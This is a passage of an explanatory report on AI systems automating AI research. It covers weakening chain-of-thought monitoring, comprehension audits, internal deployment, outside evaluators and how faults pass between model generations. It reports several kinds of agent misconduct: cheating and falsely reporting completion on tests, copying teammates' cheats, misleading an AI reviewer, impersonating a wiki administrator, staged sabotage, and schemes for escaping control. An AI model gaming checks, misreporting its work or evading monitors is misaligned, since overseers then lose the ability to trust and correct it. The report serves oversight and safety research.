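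If each transcript had been only a million tokens long, reading them all at a normal speed would have taken one person more than thirty working years. METR used AI instead, which cost about $400,000. OpenAI had to raise the limit on how much text METR's AI could process per minute from 40 million tokens to 400 million. METR warned in its report, quoted by Axios, that it had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". So even a team dedicated to studying a single incident could not read all the evidence itself.

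### When the reasoning is a poorer guide

Today's models write out much of their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Monitors and investigators can examine this text as well as the agent's actions. Reading it is often the easiest way to find out why an agent did something.

This reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch bad behavior are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

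OpenAI's own tests suggest the same. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company's ability to rely on reading models' reasoning is "progressively diminishing", although the method remains critical for studying the newest models. Pachocki hopes that new techniques can reverse some of the decline, and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can advance. The admission is notable because OpenAI has made this method its main way of checking whether its training worked. Companies are also relying more on automated monitoring because people can't keep up with the output, just as one of the main sources of information for that monitoring is getting worse.

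### Did anyone ever understand every line?

A skeptic could reply that the companies might manage without reading the code, because they have already built useful systems without fully understanding them. Nobody at a large software company ever understood all of its code. Engineers have always used libraries they never read and trusted colleagues whose work they never checked, and hardly anyone reads the instructions a compiler produces. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", and no one has ever been able to explain in detail how a frontier model arrives at its answers.

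AI may even be better than people at checking code. An automated reviewer reads the eight-hundredth line as carefully as the first. Anthropic's reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that led to past incidents on claude.ai. Clear code by an agent could also be easier to follow than a tired engineer's shortcut. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code has caught up with human code in quality since late 2025, and the company counts code as good only if another engineer can understand it and build on it.

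The test on past bugs supports adding AI review to human review, but not replacing human review with AI. It included only bugs that people had already missed. Suppose that people catch 80 bugs out of 100 and the AI reviewer catches a third of the remaining 20, or about 7. Together they catch 87. But nobody knows how many of the first 80 the AI would catch alone. If it caught 60 of them, a company that dropped human review would go from catching 80 bugs to catching 67. If it caught all 80, the company would still catch 87 without human review.

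The comparison with compilers is also weaker than it looks. A compiler follows fixed rules that engineers have tested over decades, whereas an agent makes choices about what the program should do, and some of them matter. In the earlier example of the broken data pipeline, a test that checked only whether the job finished would have passed even if the agent had skipped every unreadable file. Someone who understood the pipeline would have asked what happened to the missing files.

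Even when no one person understood all of a large project, someone usually knew each component and could answer questions about it. With agents, there may be components that no person has ever understood. Bodkin and colleagues think AI review can't substitute for human understanding until somebody proves that it is adequate. They also know of no frontier company whose everyday work uses the research methods meant to help people supervise more capable AI.

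The skeptic's case is strongest for routine code with good tests, such as the hundreds of small fixes to Anthropic's API errors, where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to repair. It is weaker for code that determines what the next model learns, because a fault there may not produce an error message, and removing it after training can mean retraining the model. It is also weaker for the monitors, since people would be relying on them to find problems everywhere else.

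### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which tests the people instead of the code. An outside expert picks one piece of work, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. However many agents took part, the people who directed the work and accepted its results then have to explain it in person, much as a student defends a thesis.

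The auditors study the code, the results and the records of past decisions without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice so nobody can cram. For perhaps ninety minutes, the team explains what it built, why it chose that design and how the system can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers.

In the spreadsheet project described earlier, an auditor might ask why the team planted those particular errors in the training data, or what the code does with a file it can't open. The team would have to know the design, the code's behavior and the history of its own decisions in depth, and be familiar with the results. It would not have to explain why the network gives a certain answer, because nobody in the industry can. No one person would have to know everything, as long as someone on the team could answer each important question.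 If an expert on an important system left, the others would have about two months to relearn what that person knew.

A team could pass, pass on the condition that it fills a gap by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the company could not release any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team showed that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release systems. The company would not punish individuals, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know. Even the possibility of an audit might help. In experiments from the 1990s, people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less to automated advice.

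Auditors can examine only a small sample of a company's work. If a share f of all work would fail, and they choose n pieces at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of work that nobody adequately understands | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

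A few dozen audits would therefore be enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding. They would probably miss a single dangerous gap in an otherwise well-run company, unless the auditors knew where to look. Signs such as very short reviews or missing documentation could guide them, but Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tested whether those signs predict a failure.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months, taking about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and give them access. For a company with thousands of employees, 150 hours is very little. A failed audit would be a greater burden, because it could hold up a valuable model while competitors released theirs. The company would then be tempted to weaken the standard, which is why Bodkin and colleagues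 eventually want the law to require the audits. They concede that qualified auditors are scarce, and that many would depend on the companies for access or income.

Another weakness is that an audit tests only whether people understand their work, so a team could pass by perfectly explaining a badly chosen experiment. The bigger weakness is that nobody has tried the method at a frontier company. If a trial found no gaps, either the staff understand their work well or the audit can't detect when they don't. To help tell which, auditors could also question a few people about a project they had never worked on. If those people passed, it would show that the audit can't detect a lack of understanding.

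## How much can outsiders see?

Outsiders see only a small part of how AI companies automate their research, and the companies choose most of what outsiders see. Companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can use them, and many legal duties begin only when a company releases a model. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let a few independent evaluators see more, but the companies still have a large say in how much of the evidence everyone else can read.

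### At work before release

The public usually learns about a model when the company launches it. By then the model may have spent months writing code and running experiments. METR learned when each model at Anthropic had become available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this as one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment. Some of the models METR counted were still unreleased, so a timeline of public launches would have left them out.

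Automation makes the delay between a model's first internal use and its release more important. Suppose a company always uses its models internally for three months before release. If its pace of progress doubles, those three months contain as much progress as six months used to, so the public falls further behind. The company can also use the unreleased model during that time to help build its successor.

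The public can also learn of accidents late. In 2026, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. In late May they began editing under an administrator's name, with one account name that differed from the real one by a single Cyrillic letter. The public found out in September. OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026).

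### Apollo Research's two dangers

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) warned that nobody seemed to be governing internal deployment, and that companies would have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable workers. The first company to automate their work could extend its lead by using its models to build better ones. It might then gain more from using a model than from selling access to it, and might never release some models.

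One danger is loss of control. A "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could start doing research before anyone noticed. Inside the company, it might have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public product. Its work would give it access to code and computing power, which it could use to gain more of both. If it had also replaced some of the safety researchers, fewer people would be able to catch it.

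The other danger is concentrated power. A company that wanted the labor of 100,000 researchers would once have had to hire them, and many people would have noticed. With automated research, a few executives could command that much labor without telling anyone. Stix and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion inside one company could give it enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before governments knew what was happening.

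Both scenarios are hypothetical. Stix and colleagues conceded that no public evidence showed whether companies were using their internal models with too little scrutiny. They recommended that companies test models for scheming before internal use, restrict who can use them, set up an oversight board, share key facts with government agencies and plan for emergencies. They also pointed to existing rules that limit what companies can do internally with new chemicals and pesticides, and what laboratories can do with dangerous pathogens.

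Since then, companies have paid more attention to the first danger. Anthropic's risk reports now have a section on automated research, and OpenAI has asked Apollo Research to examine whether its models have tried to subvert its controls during internal use. The outside assessments at the two companies have covered loss of control and the pace of research, but not concentrated power.

### What the law requires

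Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. Most used "deploy" in a way that could cover more than public release, and a few explicitly included internal use. But a company may not act on a broad reading until a regulator or court requires it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer's public report on a new model is due only at release. But large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this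 materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, the developer has 15 days to report it, even if the model was never released.

The public can't request the summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records rules. The law also doesn't require companies to measure how much of their research AI does.

SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. The law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so some of those models may still exceed the threshold. But one of the world's best models could be doing a company's research without being covered by the law's clauses on internal use.

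New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules for internal models, which outsiders can't tell from a published framework.

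In the European Union, most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the market. The act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model building its successor is doing research the act exempts. A regulator could reply that the work is essential to the product the company will later sell, or that a test is no longer purely internal once an agent breaks into someone else's computers.

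### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's pace had roughly doubled, is the most detailed outside look at automated research so far. Anthropic gave METR separate figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR called the access unprecedented, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not request or receive a chance to try the unreleased models.

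METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. A table in METR's report lists what it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

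Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence METR used but not what most of it showed. METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter, but it would have let other people try those interpretations. Critics who think extra research compute explains much of the speedup, for example, can't test their idea against the figures METR saw.

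METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. We therefore can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed the company. But the split is one of the few figures that could show whether safety research is getting its share of the speedup, and outsiders have no good way to work it out themselves.

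METR was not paid for the report, as Chan and Huamani note, although Salvaggio describes it as commissioned by Anthropic. METR still depends on AI companies for access to their models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says they have also provided model access and free tokens. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

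### Two versions of one estimate

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa. But it also wrote in the private report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

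The two versions are consistent, since both put the most likely value below 2. The difference matters because a doubling caused by AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Someone who read only the public version would think the company was confident it had not reached the threshold, when it privately thought it might have. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the mid-July models was low.

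METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" in its February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including that survey, so an ordinary reader could hardly have found the mistake. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

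### Fourteen things to measure

Outside evaluators can learn only from the records a company keeps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and researchers could track. They are meant to show how far automation has gone, whether it is speeding up progress, and the size of the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

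| Kind of measure | What it covers | Example | What the example would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Tests of AI's research skills; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of oversight; tests for misalignment; gains in computing efficiency | Instruct an AI to sabotage research in a test environment, and count how often the company's checks catch it | How well the checks work |
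| Surveys | Staff views on productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Ask how far AI influenced the choice of a major training run | Whether AI is starting to set the company's direction |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Compare defect rates in AI's work under different levels of review | Whether faulty work gets past reviewers |
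| Facts about the organization | Research staff and their performance; uses of computing power; its share of research spending; AI's permissions | List the actions AI can take without human approval | How much authority the company has handed over |

The total number of defects isn't enough to show whether an AI's work has become worse. Suppose AI makes 1,000 changes to a company's code each week. People review 800 of them, and 1 percent of those have defects, compared with 3 percent of the 200 that nobody reviews, for a total of 14 defective changes. If the company later reviews only 200 and both rates stay the same, the total will rise to 26. The separate rates would show that the increase came from less review rather than from the AI becoming worse. The company would still need to compare similar kinds of work, since it may well skip review only where a mistake would do little harm.

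Chan and colleagues expect the measures to be most useful together. It would be worrying, for example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while the defect rate in its work was rising.

Companies already publish some of this information, including benchmark scores, though Chan and colleagues warn that companies may leave out weak results. Anthropic has published counts of merged code and a staff poll on productivity. OpenAI has reported how quickly its coding agents' share of research compute grew. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI has also released data on how well its models predict text.

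Outsiders lack most of the figures that would be most useful for judging oversight. Defect rates at different levels of review, for example, would help explain why Anthropic's staff correct Claude less often than they used to. Another missing figure is how companies divide their computing power, which Chan and colleagues recommend tracking. The check that Anthropic dropped would have supplied that figure. As late as October 2026, *TIME* described a report on companies' efforts to build self-improving AI as "a rare look" (Perrigo, 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*).

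Some of the measures are too sensitive to publish, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies give them to governments in confidence. Governments could then publish combined figures for the whole industry. But an average can hide the company that most needs attention. If two companies used 10 percent of their computing power for safety and a third used 1 percent, the simple average would be 7 percent.

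### Why the companies keep secrets

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help people misuse AI, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could show other labs how to go faster.

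This is a serious reason, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already developing too fast. A company that published the methods behind its own acceleration would probably help its competitors accelerate too. But it applies much better to a training method than to the share of computing power spent on safety, because a competitor would learn little from that share about building a better model. The company also decides for itself which details are too dangerous to share.

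*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that confidential checks can't yet replace public evidence. A financial auditor can work in private because accountants have agreed on how to measure a company's profits. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, and companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Even good scores on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test. Researchers need to see one another's evidence to work out better methods.

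OpenAI has called for mandatory tracking of automated research. A requirement that covered every company would weaken the commercial objection, since no company would have to reveal its figures while its competitors kept theirs secret. It would do less to reduce the risk of misuse, unless the figures went only to a regulator. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic to find out what it knows. Lawmakers could then see the evidence without necessarily publishing it.

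### Evaluators inside the companies

For now, the companies prefer to bring in evaluators they have chosen. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six-person team has company hardware and office space and can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate.

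The lack of a veto is important, but METR's November report shows that a company can leave an evaluator's conclusions unchanged and still remove much of the evidence for them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for subverting OpenAI's controls, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than independent evaluation, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

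OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record such as a log. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or exaggerated claims, but it could keep true ones out of the report.

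Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same level of access as employees. OpenAI instead grants access according to what each evaluation needs, so an assessor who notices something odd may not have permission to look into it, as an employee could. The first assessments also focus on alignment and safeguards, so they probably won't show whether AI is speeding up OpenAI's research as it seems to be at Anthropic.

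METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed regular assessments of each company as a whole, which METR would combine into a public account of the risk from the entire industry. To compare companies fairly, METR would need similar access at all of them. It currently has broad access to Anthropic's internal tools, but its first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers only one training run.

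## Would faults grow or shrink as models build their successors?

Nobody knows yet whether faults will grow or shrink as AI models build their successors. They will shrink if each generation's checks remove faults faster than the models copy old ones and add new ones. There is strong evidence that AI agents make mistakes, cheat on tests and copy one another's cheating, but much less about which faults pass from one generation of models to the next. AI can also help find fixes. So far it has done this well on safety problems that a computer can score, but these may not be the most important ones.

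### How a fault reaches the next model

Suppose that AI now does most of the work in the spreadsheet project from the first section. The current model writes thousands of practice spreadsheets, with answers, for its successor to learn from. Accountants often write a loss of 500 as (500). If the model reads this as a gain, its answers will contain the same mistake, and the successor will learn to make it.

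The model might also write the grader, the program that scores the successor's attempts during reinforcement learning. A wrong rule in the grader affects every attempt, whereas a wrong answer in the practice data affects only one example. For instance, a grader that gave full marks to any confident answer would teach the successor to sound confident. If the same model wrote both the answers and the grader, the grader would probably contain the same mistake about the losses, and would reward it instead of exposing it.

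Agents also run the experiments people use to choose a training method. An agent might try a method ten times, get one good result by luck and report only that one. The company would then train its next model with a method that doesn't work. That model would be worse than people believe, even though it inherited no trait from the agent.

Faults can last longest in code, because code stays in use after the model that wrote it has been replaced. The shortcut that made the data pipeline skip unreadable files, for example, would affect every later model until someone noticed. Other agents might also copy the shortcut into new programs, since they often use existing code as a guide.

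Training can remove a fault as well as pass it on. If people or a different model wrote the grader, the successor would probably lose points for misreading a loss and would stop doing it.

### Honest error, cheating and sabotage

An agent makes an honest error when it tries to do a task properly and fails. In reward hacking, it pursues a high score instead of the purpose of the task. In sabotage, it would deliberately damage the work to serve an aim its developers did not intend. The fault could look the same in all three cases, but an agent that is trying to pass a check, or to hide something from it, will tend to leave faults that the check misses.

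There is plenty of evidence that models make honest mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point to convincing but false mathematical proofs in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. They also expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers were testing for.

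Reward hacking is also well documented. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the models' developers showing that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of attempts. Such tasks are an extreme case, and Transluce found far less misreporting in ordinary coding sessions.

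Cheating is more likely than a random error to grow, because training can strengthen it. If a grader rewards a cheat, the model learns to cheat more, both on that task and on others. Che and Wu found in *Greed Is Learned* (2026) that reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase a visible score, such as an account balance or a performance dashboard. The model also chased the score in kinds of work it had not trained on, at the expense of the real task.

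The evidence for sabotage is the weakest and comes from staged tests. In one, a model that had learned to fake a pass on coding tests was later given a research codebase, where it tried to undermine code meant to prevent such cheating. This shows that a model can go from cheating to sabotage, but not how often models do so outside tests. There seems to be no public case of a model deliberately corrupting its successor's training.

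Bowkis and colleagues leave sabotage out of their argument because they think the process could fail without it. They imagine a company that uses each generation of agents to help judge whether the next one is safe. If well-meaning agents and people overlook a serious problem, the company will start using a misaligned model, which will help judge its own successor and could sabotage the process.

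### A small fault over ten generations

A simple model shows how much depends on the checks:

next fault rate = k(1 − c) × current fault rate

Here k is the number of faults that each existing fault would cause in the next model if nobody intervened, and c is the share of those faults that people or other AI systems catch in time. As an invented example, suppose k is 2, since one bad rule in a grader can cause several bad habits, and 1 percent of the first model's actions are faulty.

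| Share of faults caught | Multiplier | After one generation | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.8% | 0.33% | 0.11% |

Catching 60 percent of faults instead of 40 percent makes the final fault rate almost 60 times lower. After one generation, though, the rates are 0.8 and 1.2 percent, and a company could easily mistake that difference for noise.

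The table covers only inherited faults. If each generation also added new faults to 0.1 percent of its actions, a multiplier of 0.8 would make the fault rate settle at 0.5 percent instead of falling to zero, because at that rate each generation would remove as many faults as it added.

It also assumes that all faults are equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that nine-tenths of the original faults are obvious and halve with each generation, while the other tenth are subtle and grow by a factor of 1.2. The total would fall from 1 percent to about 0.26 percent over four generations, and then rise to 0.62 percent by the tenth. By then nearly all the remaining faults would be subtle. A company that counted only the faults it found would see steady improvement.

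Better models could raise or lower the multiplier. They make fewer simple mistakes, which lowers k, but people may find the remaining mistakes harder to spot, which lowers c. User feedback helps with only some faults. Customers will complain about a misread loss, but probably not about a model that behaves well only when there are signs that someone is watching.

A falling fault rate doesn't guarantee less harm. If a new model had half the fault rate but did ten times as much unsupervised work, it would take five times as many faulty actions.

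Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound until people lost control of the models. It says models might instead fix misalignment or, failing that, be wise enough to halt development. There seem to be no published measurements of k or c for successive frontier models, so there is no direct evidence for either outcome.

### Traits hidden in training data

A model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. When they asked this copy for its favorite animal, it chose the owl about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. A misaligned model also passed on some of its misalignment this way, even after the researchers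 removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

Reading the data would not have revealed the trait, because the data contained nothing suspicious. But the effect disappeared when the two models came from different pre-trained networks. The risk is therefore greatest when a company has a model write post-training data for an improved version of itself, and much lower when the successor starts from a newly trained network. The experiment fine-tuned the second model only on the first one's output. Real training mixes data from many sources, which might dilute the trait.

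### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code for particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the bad test, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

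In many of the experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label that showed whether the system had accepted it. These results come from separate experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
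| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In the worked example above, catching a fault removes it, but here the rejected cheats stayed where other agents could read them. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

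Agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance seems to give them permission, or because it shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Both explanations have support. One sentence saying that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had no cheat to copy. Rejected cheats also spread, and those showed agents a method without giving them permission.

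Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate do so. Only 12 did if an honest agent had posted a warning, and only 2 after two warnings. In another experiment, once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Whether the habit lasts matters most for inheritance. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, with the figures at 39 and 32 percent. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. All 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next problem.

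The cheating that Vaid found spread quickly, but the models themselves did not change, and a new agent started with almost no tendency to cheat. The habit could become permanent if a company trained its next model on the accepted work, including the cheats. Vaid calls this an important open problem.

The results also differ by model. About four-fifths of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the bad test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in another study that Vaid cites.

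Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind research project where agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by changing what its symbols meant. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents that looked there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs instead. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 of the remaining problems. A company might use a library of accepted proofs like this one to train its next model.

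It is harder to tell how much agents influence each other outside experiments. In 2026, OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a shared message board. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's planted cheats avoid this problem because Vaid decided which agents would see them.

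### Can AI do the safety research too?

If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, the checks could improve along with the models. In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of this idea in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

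Researchers measure success by how much of a performance gap they recover:

share recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 percent, for example, and the best possible score was 80, recovering 23 percent of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6, and recovering 97 percent would bring it to 79.4.

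*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 percent at a cost of about $18,000. The agents chose their own methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and gave each agent a rough direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers.

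The comparison favored the agents, which had far more working hours and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. A better test is whether their methods work on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on math problems and 47 percent on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second best recovered 75 percent on math but worsened performance on coding.

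Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems. The gain was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues say this method had recovered 78 percent in the original experiment, so its failure doesn't show that the 97 percent method would also have failed. They suspect they applied it too simply, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit features specific to the models and data they were working with.

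Some agents also cheated. On the math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and had the strong one choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. If they had missed this one, they would have had an excellent score but no progress on the research problem. A misreported experiment like this can mislead the people who train the next model.

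### Fixing known faults in a stronger model

A larger study in August gave agents ten known faults to fix, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. It appeared on Anthropic's research blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The full paper's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is more cautious and fits the results better.

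For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. Every attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five safety benchmarks. A method got credit only if it improved every benchmark without clearly damaging the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so a company that relied on a single measure could easily overestimate its progress.

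Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

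The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was also a Claude model and may have missed some cases.

The last part of the study is the most relevant to successors, because a weaker model had to fix a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Anthropic calculated that this solution was roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its normal procedure.

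This is good evidence that a model can remove known faults from a more capable one. The efficiency figure is less impressive than it sounds, since Anthropic's normal training has to do much more than fix ten faults. Sonnet 5 also refined its solutions using the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would last through a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks, when a model might learn to cheat again.

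### Why safety results are harder to check

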